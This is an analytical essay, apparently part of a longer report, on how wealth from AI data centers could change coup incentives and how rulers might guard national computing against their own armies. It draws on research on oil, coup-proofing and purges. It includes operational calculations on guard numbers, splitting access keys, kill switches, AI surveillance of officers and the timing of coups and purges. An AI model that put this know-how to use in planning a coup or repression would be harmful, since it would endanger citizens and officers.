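By Qi's bet, plotters should attempt a coup only if their chance of success, *p*, is high enough:

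$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the loss from failure, *C*, and the value of winning, *B*, are both 1, plotters need a better than 50% chance of success to justify a coup attempt. If computing wealth raises *B* to 1.5, they need only a better than 40% chance. The added wealth would therefore give plotters whose chances lie between 40% and 50% a new reason to act.

A richer prize therefore brings more attempts, and the additional ones are less likely to succeed. Suppose ten groups of plotters have chances of success of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If groups act only when their chance is at least 50%, five act, with an average chance of 75%. If a richer prize lowers that threshold to 40%, a sixth group joins them and the average falls to 70%.

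In this example the average is far above the threshold, while real coups succeed only about half the time. A working paper by Capozza (2026), *When Coups Win*, offers an explanation. In his model, plotters watch their prospects and act as soon as the odds justify the risk of execution. They therefore act close to the threshold, and the success rate reflects their ratio of risk to reward rather than the strength of the regimes they attack. A rate of one half would mean that *B* and *C* are roughly equal, as Qi assumed. Capozza thinks this is also why the success rate barely changed while the number of attempts fell sharply.

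If he is right, computing wealth that raised *B* by half would lower the success rate towards 40%. But his reading assumes that plotters can wait and can judge their chances accurately. Officers who expect to be arrested in the morning have to act whatever their odds, and overconfident ones will act too early.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, start from the same payoffs but interpret the record differently. In their model, the benefits of overthrow determine whether anyone attempts it. Success depends on both those benefits and the regime's strength, so success rates do provide information about regimes. Larger benefits also make people more willing to join, which helps the coup succeed.

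In the simplest version of their model, a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants it needs is below *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the benefit of success divided by the cost of failure. Raising *b* from 1 to 1.5 raises this limit from 50% to 60%, so a regime that falls only if 55% join would survive at *b* = 1 but fall at *b* = 1.5.

Greater wealth from computing would tempt weaker groups to attempt a coup, which would lower the success rate. But it would also win each group more support, provided that the officers who join expect a share, and that would raise the success rate. The number of attempts should therefore rise, while the success rate could go up or down.

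### Onshore and offshore oil

Oil is the obvious place to look for evidence that wealth tempts coup plotters, but Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, writes that no earlier empirical study had found a link between oil and coups. He assembled new data that separate each country's onshore and offshore oil production. An earlier version of the paper (2014) covered 172 countries from 1900 to 2012.

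Nordvik's published article examines the effects of sharp changes in the oil price. Most governments can't control the world price, so a jump raises their oil income for reasons that have little to do with local plots. Nordvik finds that price rises promote coups in countries that produce mainly onshore and prevent them in countries that produce mainly offshore. A study that mixed the two kinds of country could easily find no overall effect, because the opposite effects would cancel out.

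The value of the oil can't explain this difference. A barrel is worth the same to a new ruler whether it came from onshore or offshore, so a higher price should raise *B* in both kinds of country. Nordvik suggests that the army is the reason. Onshore oil, unlike offshore oil, leads rulers to build up their armed forces, and a large army may turn on the ruler who built it. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, describe the same dilemma more generally: leaders strengthen the military to keep it content and to fight their enemies, but this creates a force that can overthrow them.

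Nordvik calls the army a likely mechanism but does not claim to have proved it. Offshore money may also reach the treasury more reliably, leaving the ruler with more to buy loyalty.

*Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) estimates how oil prices affect armed conflict in onshore and offshore producers, using data on 132 countries from 1962 to 2009. It multiplies changes in the world oil price by the average share of each country's economy that came from onshore and offshore production. For a large onshore producer like Iraq, it estimates that a one-standard-deviation price rise adds 3 percentage points to the probability that conflict escalates, or 28% of the average probability. For Azerbaijan, a large offshore producer, the same rise lowers the probability by an estimated 1.6 points, or 39%. Price rises switch from reducing the probability to increasing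 it when onshore oil makes up more than about 38% of production.

Their explanation is looting. Rebels can steal onshore oil and buy weapons with the proceeds, but nearly all offshore income goes to the government. Let *δ* be the share of onshore oil that rebels steal. Let *γ* be how many times more an extra dollar raises their fighting capacity, in percentage terms, than it raises the government's. A price rise helps the rebels more than the government when the onshore share of production exceeds

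$$\frac{1}{\delta(1+\gamma)}.$$

If rebels steal 40% of onshore oil and *γ* is 4, a price rise favours them only if more than 50% of the oil is onshore. This threshold rises as theft falls, and if rebels steal less than 20%, a price rise can never favour them, even if all the oil is onshore.

The model also has a middle range in which a price rise makes the rebels relatively weaker and they fight harder anyway, tempted by the greater value of controlling the state. But the looting half of the argument fits coups poorly. Plotters inside an army already have weapons, vehicles and a payroll, so they don't need to steal crude oil to equip themselves. Nordvik's explanation, in which the ruler pays for the force that overthrows him, fits coups better.

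### New discoveries

Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, question the use of price shocks because trouble in a large producer, though not a small one, can move the world price, as Iran's revolution did in 1979. Production figures are also affected by politics, since a ruler can pump more oil when he feels threatened. Brausmann and Grieg instead use discoveries of giant oil and gas fields, those with at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas, because a ruler who orders drilling can't choose when it will succeed.

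They studied 527 autocratic leaders in 121 countries, of whom 79 found at least one giant field. A discovery lowered the yearly risk of overthrow by roughly 40% to 50% and multiplied the leader's remaining time in office by about 2.29. A dictator who would otherwise have lasted ten years but finds oil in his fifth would last about sixteen and a half. Discoveries early in a leader's rule helped most. As a check, they moved each discovery date five years earlier and found no effect.

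The study's main data on overthrow include assassinations and revolutions as well as coups, so it also uses Powell and Thyne's list to examine coups alone. It concludes that discoveries protect leaders mainly by delaying coups, and less by making them fail.

*Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d'état* (Langø, Bell and Wolford, 2022) finds that coup attempts are unusually likely in the years just after an oil discovery, though they usually fail. The paper models bargaining between a ruler and potential plotters, and tests the model on countries around the world from 1980 to 2010. Oil already in production makes the state more valuable, but it also pays for coup-proofing and for favours to possible plotters, so the two effects offset each other. After a new discovery, everyone knows about the wealth before the ruler can spend it.

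Qi's bet shows why plotters might take such poor odds. Suppose they have a 40% chance of success today and *B* and *C* both equal 1. They need 50%, so they wait. Then an oil discovery doubles *B*, which lowers the threshold to 33%, so their 40% chance is now enough. They also expect that in five years the ruler will have bought enough loyalty to cut that chance to 10%. The ruler could promise them a share of the oil, but he could break the promise once he is strong. So they act now, despite a 60% chance of failure.

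Part of the disagreement may come from which years the researchers count. Brausmann and Grieg treat a leader as having oil from the year of his first discovery until he leaves office. If the yearly risk of a coup were normally 5%, rose to 8% for three years after a discovery, and then dropped to 2% for twelve, the average over the fifteen years would be 3.2%, about a third below normal. Researchers could therefore find that a discovery lowers or raises the risk of a coup, depending on whether they look at all fifteen years or only the first three.

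Researchers also disagree about when oil money arrives. Production typically starts six to eight years after a discovery, which would give plotters years to act. Brausmann and Grieg reply that a ruler can borrow against the oil at once, while lenders are unlikely to finance a coup that may fail. Angola's experience supports their argument. Andersen and colleagues describe how its government borrowed against future offshore oil revenue, bought weapons and launched an offensive against the UNITA rebels in 1999.

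Studies of oil and armed conflict also disagree. In *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, Lei and Michaels (2011) estimate that giant discoveries since 1946 raised the incidence of internal conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, and by more in countries that had experienced a coup or armed conflict in the previous decade. Other researchers have found no clear link between oil wealth and the start of civil wars.

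The amount of wealth at stake may matter less than these debates suggest. In LSE's statistical work, the military's influence in government was the strongest predictor of coups, more than six times as important as the next variable. A country whose officers have never had a say in politics may become very rich without those officers being able to seize the wealth.

### How much computing wealth a ruler could take

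*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more chips in effect has a larger workforce and can outcompete others. The paper is about rivalry between countries, but the wealth from those chips would also make a country more valuable to govern.

A rough calculation suggests it would take many data centers to change plotters' minds. The 100-megawatt site described earlier holds about 70,000 chips. If every chip rents for $2 an hour all year, the site takes in about $1.2 billion, as much as an oil field producing 48,000 barrels a day at $70 a barrel. If half of that is profit and the state takes a fifth of the profit in tax, the government receives about $120 million a year.

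Suppose a government has a budget of $10 billion, and the value of holding office, *B*, rises in proportion to the government's income. Raising *B* by half, as in the first example, would require another $5 billion a year. That would take about forty such sites, drawing four gigawatts in total. If the state owned the sites and kept all the profit, eight would be enough. These prices and shares are assumptions, but they show that ownership matters at least as much as the number of chips.

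Wealth from computing is also harder to keep than oil wealth. Oil can stay in the ground while a new government consolidates power, but chips lose value as better ones appear, and nearly every country has to import the replacements. If a site's chips lose a third of their value each year, they are worth about 30% of their original price after three years. If foreign governments responded to a coup by blocking new deliveries, the new rulers would be left with aging machines. Customers with copies of their data abroad could leave long before those machines became obsolete.

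Langø and colleagues found that plotters rush to stage coups after oil discoveries. The announcement of a huge data center also tells plotters about future wealth years before it arrives, but the rush should be weaker because a coup could lead investors to cancel the project. Plotters would have a better reason to hurry if they expected the government to use the machines to watch its own officers, since a coup would then be less likely to succeed once the site opened.

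### Whether data centers need an army

If Nordvik is right about the mechanism, computing wealth endangers a ruler most when protecting it requires a large force at home. The table compares data centers with the two kinds of oil production.

| | Onshore oil | Offshore oil | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs guarding | Wells and long pipelines | A few platforms and terminals | A fenced site, power lines and cables |
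| Access for rebels or plotters | Easy by road | Difficult without ships or helicopters | Easy by road |
| What thieves can sell | Oil, for as long as it flows | Very little | Chips, once |
| Value after a coup | Stays in the ground | Stays under the seabed | Falls without new chips and customers |

Wiens (2013) distinguishes resources that come from a few concentrated points, such as oil and kimberlite diamonds, from diffuse ones that almost anyone can gather, such as timber and river diamonds. He classes oil as hard to loot, while Andersen and colleagues treat onshore oil as fairly easy to steal. A data center is about as concentrated as wealth can be. Thieves could steal valuable chips, but a rebel army could not fund itself by selling them year after year.

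Computing concentrated in a few data centers needs fewer guards than a long pipeline. If soldiers stand in pairs every 500 meters and work three shifts, each kilometer takes twelve soldiers. A data center with a four-kilometer fence needs 48, and ten such sites need 480, about one battalion. A pipeline of 1,000 kilometers needs 12,000. The officer commanding the pipeline guards would need time to gather them, but he would have far more soldiers than an officer commanding the data center guards.

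The power supply is the weak point in this comparison. The government would need another 24,000 soldiers to guard a 200-kilometer power line to each of the ten sites, but it would be cheaper to build a second line and keep diesel in the generators. Protecting data centers from strikes like Iran's in the Gulf requires air defences, which are of limited use for storming a palace.

Data centers therefore look more like offshore platforms than onshore fields in the number of guards they need. If the analogy holds, the income from them would help rulers stay in power, because rulers could spend it on loyalty without first building a large army to protect the data centers. But Nordvik's mechanism depends on how large an army rulers decide to build, and a ruler who believed that his country's future depended on its data centers might surround them with far more troops than they needed.

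### Collecting the wealth from the palace

Even plotters who want the computing wealth don't have to occupy the data centers. Whoever controls the government collects taxes on them, issues their operating licences and land leases, approves their electricity supply and signs the state's contracts for AI services. If a sovereign wealth fund owns part of a data center, the new rulers appoint the fund's directors. They can also threaten to revoke a company's licence, as Myanmar's junta did.

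Occupying a data center with soldiers would bring plotters little extra wealth and could reduce the site's value, because the company's engineers might stop work or leave and its suppliers might stop deliveries.

Plotters might still send a company of troops to guard the site if they feared that the losing side would wreck it. Suppose *C* is 1 and *B* is 1.5, of which computing wealth makes up 0.5. The plotters have an even chance of winning, and an unguarded site has a 20% risk of being destroyed. Guarding it is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05. In the earlier estimate, sending the same company to the palace raised the chance of success by about 12 percentage points. Because success both gains *B* and avoids *C*, this is worth 0.12 × 2.5, or 0.30. Sending the company to the palace is therefore worth six times as much as guarding the site, and it would remain the better choice even if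 the 12-point estimate were three times too high.

Purges after a coup can also reduce the value of what the plotters seize. Capozza argues that a reputation for brutal purges helps a junta only up to a point, since purging is costly and few people want to join a junta they fear too much. At the extreme, the state becomes worthless and nobody attempts a coup. A ruler can replace dismissed guards at an oil field fairly quickly. Replacing the engineers who run a country's AI systems would take much longer, especially if those who escaped warned others not to come. Plotters who understood this would value the computing wealth at less than its owners earn from it.

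## How rulers could guard national computing against coups

A ruler who thinks plotters want the country's data centers can borrow from the defences rulers have long used against their own armies. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes the ones used by the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. These governments gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion. They kept a second army beside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the officers and one another. They also encouraged regular officers to become expert soldiers, and funded all of this.

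By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein, who had led Iraq since 1979 and lost a war in 1991, was also still president. No coup removed either regime. An American invasion ended Saddam's rule in 2003, and rebels ended the Asad family's in 2024.

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often the methods work. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* draws on a list of coups across the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It finds that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives a ruler more time, but that the risk of a coup stays high even for rulers who have long held power. Ülgül and Demir conclude from Turkey's history that a country with a politically active army needs several methods at once.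 According to Albrecht and Eibl (2018), the best method depends on whether elite officers or combat officers are plotting. Nobody has studied these methods as protection for data centers, so any claim about how well they would protect compute is a forecast.

### A separate guard force

The best-studied method is counterbalancing the army with other security forces, such as a presidential guard. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data on countries' security forces with sixteen case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but doesn't make them less common. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her later book, twelve of the sixteen attempts failed. De Bruin found much more evidence that the other forces resisted, or threatened to, than that plotters struggled to coordinate with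 officers they rarely met. Members of a presidential guard have reason to fight a junta that would probably disband them.

In De Bruin's data, creating such a force is also associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt in the following year. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said that counterbalancing can provoke coup attempts, but she can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The reviewer of her book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had earlier done statistical work and come to doubt that counterbalancing prevents coups.

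Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a ruler faces a 5% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of overthrow is 2.5%. Creating a new guard force raises the chance of an attempt to 8% for one year and permanently lowers the success rate to 35%. His risk rises to 2.8% in the first year and then falls to 1.75% a year, so the force benefits him if he survives the first year.

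The closest precedent for guarding data centers this way is Saudi Arabia's National Guard, which recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a 1929 revolt. In the 1970s, the government planned to post part of the guard at Hufuf to protect the oil installations of the Eastern Province. It placed most of the guard's larger units between the capital and the regular army's bases near the borders. A Saudi officer trying to seize the government or the oil would have had to get past the guard.

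Quinlivan argues that a parallel army must be able to fight disloyal units near the places that matter, with the same kinds of weapons, and must take its orders from the ruler through a separate chain of command. It doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. The 48 guards estimated earlier for one data center would fall far short of this standard, but they may only need to delay an attack. If the machines need permission from outside every hour, the guards have to hold the building for at most an hour before the machines become useless to the attackers.

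This works only against plotters who want to use the machines. Plotters who want to keep the government from using them can still attack the power supply from outside the fence.

The kind of force the ruler chooses may matter too. When De Bruin analysed each kind separately, new militias and new intelligence services were associated with more coup attempts in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant link. Militarised police would therefore be the safer choice for data centers, especially if they already guard power stations. However, the lack of a significant link doesn't prove that military officers wouldn't object.

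De Bruin also finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt of 1965, which became a civil war. Such a war would make a data center more valuable to whichever side holds it. Seized chips are of little use in the first two days, but a war that lasts for months gives that side time to use them.

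### When the guards are the plotters

Early on 26 July 2023, soldiers of Niger's presidential guard confined President Mohamed Bazoum. Crisis Group's *The Attempted Coup in Niger* (2023) reports that officers then announced on national television that they had overthrown him. According to McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had blockaded the palace with 350 men, and at first this looked like a mutiny. Commanders from the other security forces could have moved quickly to end it, but they went on television and backed the coup.

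A guard commander's record of loyalty is poor evidence of what he will do once he expects to lose his job. Bazoum had good reason to trust Tchiani. The Hindu reports that Tchiani led the unit that stopped a coup attempt in 2021, just before Niger's first democratic handover of power. But *An anatomy of the Niger coup*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), reports that by 2023 Bazoum had dismissed the army's chief of staff and was said to be preparing to replace Tchiani, who had run the 700-strong guard for a decade.

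The commander of a data center guard would be less dangerous than Tchiani. Tchiani's 350 men captured the president, and earlier estimates link such a capture with an 84% chance of success. The same number of men at a data center would capture machines they couldn't operate. A ruler can keep it that way by not giving the guards the credentials. Letting the guard commander lock the machines in an emergency would be faster than calling an engineer, but it would also let one officer switch off the government's computing without using force.

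*Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), in ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, reports that General Prince C. Johnson III, chief of staff of Liberia's armed forces, urged governments in the region to limit the power of presidential guards and other elite forces close to the head of state. He did so the day after the coup began. Applied to computing, his advice would mean a small guard at each data center and no single commander for all of them.

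The guard remained a source of tension after Tchiani took power. The law firm Steptoe, in a note on the failed coup of August 2026, cites media reports that officers resented the guard's preferential treatment. A researcher interviewed by DW said that most of Niger's soldiers earn less than €150 a month and that many support six or more relatives. If data center guards had better pay and better AI tools than soldiers fighting a war, those soldiers could resent them too.

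Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* argues that the main threat to Tchiani, Niger's ruler, is now divisions in the military rather than civilian opponents. Tchiani used Russian troops against plotters in 2026, and a ruler in his position could also have foreign troops guard a data center. Foreign troops would have less reason than local officers to seize power for themselves, but their government would have armed men at the data center and could threaten to withdraw them.

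### Relatives in charge of AI companies

Quinlivan calls the people a ruler can rely on a "community of trust", and works out how many soldiers such a community can supply. With a population structure like Iraq's, men aged 20 to 39 make up about 14% of a community. A community therefore needs more than 70,000 people to fill a division of 10,000, even if all of those men serve. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraqis, or roughly 20,000 people, so it could not have filled a division.

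Guarding compute takes far fewer people. If men of that age make up 14% of the same tribe, it would have about 2,800 of them, almost six times the 480 guards estimated earlier for ten data centers. Skilled staff are the bottleneck, because if one person in 5,000 can administer a large AI site, the tribe would supply only four. A ruler who wants family control would therefore probably put a relative in charge of the company and hire outsiders to run the machines. The relative could choose who receives the most powerful credentials and might hear early about unusual requests from officers.

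Members of the ruling families already lead AI companies in two Gulf monarchies. In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and MGX, an AI investment company founded in 2024. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the AI company Humain, which he launched in May 2025, and the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which owns Humain.

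These appointments match what a coup-proofing ruler would do, but they also have good commercial explanations. Large AI sites cost billions of dollars, and in the Gulf most of that money comes from state funds that the families already control. Foreign partners want someone who can promise land, electricity and permits, and buying advanced American chips involves negotiations between governments. The families have not singled out AI, either. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs a sovereign wealth fund and a large bank, and the Saudi fund owns businesses far from national defence, including football and video games.

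Foreign companies' involvement also complicates the coup-proofing explanation. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and received a seat on its board, which a ruling family would be unlikely to allow if its main concern were keeping control away from outsiders. But a foreign partner could itself protect against a coup, because local plotters would find it harder to threaten an American company's engineers abroad.

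A chairman's title is weak evidence of who holds the credentials or which troops guard the data centers. Better evidence of coup-proofing would be rules such as one that lets only the ruler's relatives approve military use of the machines, or one that keeps regular army officers out of the sites. The known facts about G42, MGX and Humain are at least as consistent with ordinary state business as with coup-proofing.

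Relying on relatives is also risky, because in monarchies they are often the people best placed to take over. Sheikh Zayed, the father of both the Emirati president and Sheikh Tahnoon, replaced his brother as ruler of Abu Dhabi in 1966. Qatar's crown prince overthrew his father in 1995. These examples illustrate a general risk and are not evidence of anyone's present intentions.

A relative with technical responsibilities can also do harm without trying to take power. Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials to bind them to him. One of these officials, Hussein Kamel, ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected to Jordan in 1995 and talked to United Nations weapons inspectors. Iraq could not undo the loss of its secrets. A relative who had chosen every administrator of a country's AI systems could do comparable damage.

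### Splitting the machines and the keys

Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia ran security agencies with overlapping duties, and each reported separately to the leadership. An officer who recruited one agency still had to fear the others. Rulers also commonly rotate commanders between posts so that none builds a personal following.

A ruler could give the army, the interior ministry and his own office separate data centers and move senior administrators every year or two. A disloyal administrator would then control only part of the system, and not for long. But separate data centers protect a service only if another agency can take it over, which requires agencies that distrust one another to hold copies of each other's data. After a rotation, the new administrator may need months to learn a complicated system, and the old one may still know its weaknesses.

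Dividing the key offers more precise control. Suppose five rival officials each hold a share of the key that keeps a military AI service running, and each official has a 30% chance of helping the plotters, whether out of sympathy or at gunpoint. The others stay with the government. The ruler must decide how many shares the machines should require to keep the service running.

| Shares required | Plotters can run the service | Government can't run it |
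|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

A ruler should require four or five shares if the main fear is that plotters will use the service, and one or two if the main fear is losing it. The table treats the five decisions as independent. Choosing bitter rivals could improve the figures in both columns if they refuse to join the same plot. Holding their weekly meeting in one room would make both worse, because soldiers could capture all five at once.

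A ruler might also want a switch that stops the army's AI systems. Quinlivan describes an older version of this in the Saudi air force, which often limits how far its aircraft can go by restricting fuel for training flights. A ruler could let drones operate only in approved areas, or give army units permission to use AI services for a day at a time. If the ruler stopped renewing that permission, plotters would have to move on the capital without those services.

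The switch protects the ruler only while he or someone he trusts holds it. Plotters who captured the switch and its holder could stop the loyal units' systems too. If the permission expires unless the ruler renews it, plotters could stop everyone's systems without finding the switch, just by holding him for a day. He could let a deputy in another city renew it, but he would then have to trust the deputy.

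### Military bases, the palace and foreign soil

A ruler could also put data centers on military bases, which already have fences, armed guards and often their own electricity. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered companies land at five bases for AI data centers, to make use of spare land and speed up construction.

A data center on a military base would be well protected against thieves, protesters and small groups of saboteurs. Its protection against a coup would depend on the base commander. Plotters would have to fight their way in if he were loyal, but if he joined them, they would hold the site before anyone outside knew that a coup had begun. A ruler who feared his army would choose a base belonging to a rival force, much as Saudi Arabia assigned its National Guard to protect oil installations.

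If the national data center were near the palace, one trusted force could protect both it and the ruler. But if that force turned on the ruler, it would capture both, and soldiers assigned to the servers would be unavailable to guard the palace. A presidential guard roughly halves the estimated chance that plotters capture the leader, so the ruler would be unwise to give up much of that protection to guard a data center. A famous data center beside the palace could also become a symbol worth seizing, like Flagstaff House in Accra.

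If a government keeps servers abroad, its own soldiers can't reach them. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg. This is called a data embassy, because Luxembourg gives the server room protection similar to an embassy's and can't enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, wanted its state to keep functioning if an enemy attacked or occupied its territory.

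An invasion leaves little doubt about which government the servers belong to, but after a coup, the country hosting a data embassy would face the same rival claims as a foreign cloud company. The new rulers could appoint a new head of the data embassy, just as they appoint new ambassadors. A government that wanted protection from coups would have to agree with the host in advance on who may give instructions if it is overthrown. It could, for example, let the host freeze changes to the land and voter registers for thirty days while ordinary services kept running. The freeze would stop plotters from rewriting those records in their first weeks, but it would also give the host some power over another country's affairs.

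The ruler would also lose contact with his data embassy if plotters cut the international cables. The host country's enemies might attack the data embassy, as Iran attacked the Emirati data centers in 2026.

### Watching the officers

Security agencies have always relied on people to watch officers, and those people can join a plot. AI models could read officers' messages, compare their movements and look for meetings unrelated to their duties. By the earlier estimate, one copy of a large model could keep up with the messages of 10,000 people.

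Finding plotters among the officers is much harder. If 20 of the 10,000 officers were plotting, and the software flagged 95% of plotters and 5% of everyone else, it would flag 19 plotters and 499 innocent officers. Fewer than 4% of the suspects would be guilty. If the ruler dismissed all 518, he would remove almost all the plotters, but he would also give hundreds of innocent armed men a grievance against him.

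Better software, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would flag about ten innocent officers, and two thirds of the people it flagged would be plotters. But the ruler has no reliable way to learn the software's false-alarm rate, because there are few real plots to test it on and plotters will change how they talk once they know about it. They can also meet in person without telephones.

Whoever runs the surveillance also gains power. An agency that can read everyone's messages can hide a plot by its own officers or invent one by someone else. The regimes Quinlivan studied dealt with this by having agencies watch one another. A ruler could do the same with AI surveillance by running two separate systems with different staff and comparing their lists of suspects.

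### When to purge, and when to cut access

Removing suspected plotters can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) gives several examples. President Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed General Pervez Musharraf while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to follow the new army chief and controlled the main state buildings within 17 hours.

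Sudduth explains with a simple model why rulers purge anyway. Let *p*₁ be the officers' chance of winning a coup today, and *p*₂ the chance they expect to have later if the ruler leaves them alone. A purge of severity *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers put up with it if waiting still leaves them at least as well off as acting now, which means that

$$c \le \frac{p_2}{p_1} - 1.$$

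If potential plotters have a 20% chance of a successful coup today and that chance would recover to 50%, the ruler can purge with a severity of up to 1.5, which holds their later chance down to 20%. If their chance is already 50% and won't rise, any purge will provoke them to attempt a coup. Rulers should therefore purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, not when they most fear one.

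One such moment comes just after a ruler has taken power in a coup, because everyone has seen that enough of the army supports him. Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders purged the military in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%. Those who came to power by coup were less likely than other leaders to be ousted by one in about their first three years, and more likely to purge in about their first six. The data exclude punishment of officers who fought against the coup, so the pattern isn't simply revenge.

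Taking away a general's AI systems would work like a partial purge, since he would keep his rank but have less chance of succeeding in a later coup. It may be easier to conceal than a dismissal. Sudduth points out that other officers usually notice a dismissal, but a service that slows down or refuses some requests can look like a technical fault. The general would still find out if he tried to use the service for something important.

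The model also implies that building a surveillance system can provoke a coup. If *p*₂ is below *p*₁, the officers do best to attack at once, even if the ruler hasn't purged anyone. For example, officers might have a 40% chance of success today. If the government announces a data center that will monitor the army and cut that chance to 20% when it opens in two years, they have a reason to act before it opens. A ruler could avoid this by waiting until officers are weak, or by announcing the site as something else.

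A failed coup gives a ruler another opportunity to protect national computing. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, measures dictators' personal power in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 on a scale from 0 to 1, which covers control of the security forces and the ruling party. Scores rose by 0.009 in an average year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 when the dictator survived one. Failed assassinations and the start of civil wars had no such effect. The paper argues that a failed coup shows the ruler who his enemies are and makes the remaining insiders more willing to accept his protective measures.

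Libya under Muammar Gaddafi is an example of how a ruler can try to guard against coups. Gaddafi at first shared power with a council of twelve officers. After some of them took part in a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, then abolished it in 1977. He also brought men from his own tribe into sensitive military posts. After another failed coup in 1980, he built up several paramilitary forces to balance the army.

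The average increases don't prove that failed coups caused them, but Timoneda and colleagues find a clear rise within three years of a failed coup after controlling for wealth, oil and military spending. The effect over a leader's whole time in office is weaker and often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats timing as essential to successful coup-proofing.

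If rulers treat compute as they have treated guards and party posts, they will tighten control over it most sharply after failed coup attempts. In the months after surviving one, a ruler could place the national data centers under his own office, replace their administrators and revoke the army's credentials, and few officers would be in a position to object. A ruler facing a strong and united army would be more likely to leave control of the data centers unchanged.

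### The price in speed and reliability

Coup-proofing tends to weaken the army it is meant to control. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 without committing the Republican Guard, then a single large brigade that existed to stop coups. Iraqi troops reached Khorramshahr within days but could not drive out its defenders. The government then gave the guard and a special forces brigade hurried training in street fighting, and the city fell on 24 October. But part of the guard still went back to Baghdad to protect the regime. The ruling party's own militia grew to perhaps 650,000 men, but it was so badly trained that it often collapsed when Iran attacked.

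Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, expects leaders with strong coup-proofing forces to be less able to threaten other countries, because counterbalancing uses up resources and makes it harder for units to fight together. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, adds that these forces do the most harm when a ruler is too afraid of a coup to send them away from the capital, which leaves him weaker against rebels elsewhere.

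A ruler who protected computing in the same way would probably make it slower and less reliable. If a service needs live approval from five agencies, and each agency's system works 99.9% of the time, all five are available 99.5% of the time. The service would be down for about 44 hours a year, compared with nine if it needed only one approval.

Separate data centers cost more as well. Suppose five agencies each need 10,000 chips at peak but 4,000 on average. Without sharing, they must buy 50,000. If their peaks rarely coincide, a shared site with 30,000 might be enough. Splitting the chips also makes it harder to train a leading model.

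The ruler may also lose good engineers. Sudduth defines a dictator's purges as targeting people who combine ability with ambition, and loyal or uncritical people usually take their places. If this happened at a company that runs the army's drones, its software could fail in a war, and losing the war because of bad software would give officers a reason to overthrow the ruler.

### The reasons governments give

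There is no well-known case of a government saying that it controls computing because it fears a coup. Nobody has searched for such statements systematically, so a less prominent one may exist. The reasons governments usually give are economic growth, limiting foreign access to their data, and keeping services running.

A ruler would gain little by announcing that he is guarding data centers against a coup. His officers would learn that he distrusts them and considers the data centers worth seizing. He also rarely needs to give this reason, because most of these measures have an ordinary explanation. Guards keep out thieves, a data embassy protects against invasion, and a military base has land to spare.

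Observers would have to look for measures that make sense only against the country's own army. One example would be a data center guard force that had anti-tank weapons and reported to the palace instead of the police. Another would be a rule that the defence ministry's AI systems shut down after a day without the ruler's approval. A country worried mainly about foreign enemies would not want that rule, because its army would stop working whenever an enemy cut off its leader.

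## When those in charge already control the AI

A president, a general or the head of an AI company may not need to capture a data center, because the job already comes with access to the AI systems inside. This is the strongest objection to the idea that a coup would involve soldiers storming data centers. Soldiers who break in gain the building and perhaps the staff, but not necessarily the credentials and model weights that these leaders may already have.

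The chief executive of an AI company can usually both use its models and change how they behave. A general can use the models on the army's systems but can't change their behavior. A head of state commands the army and the civil service, but still has to persuade or compel the private company that owns the model to cooperate.

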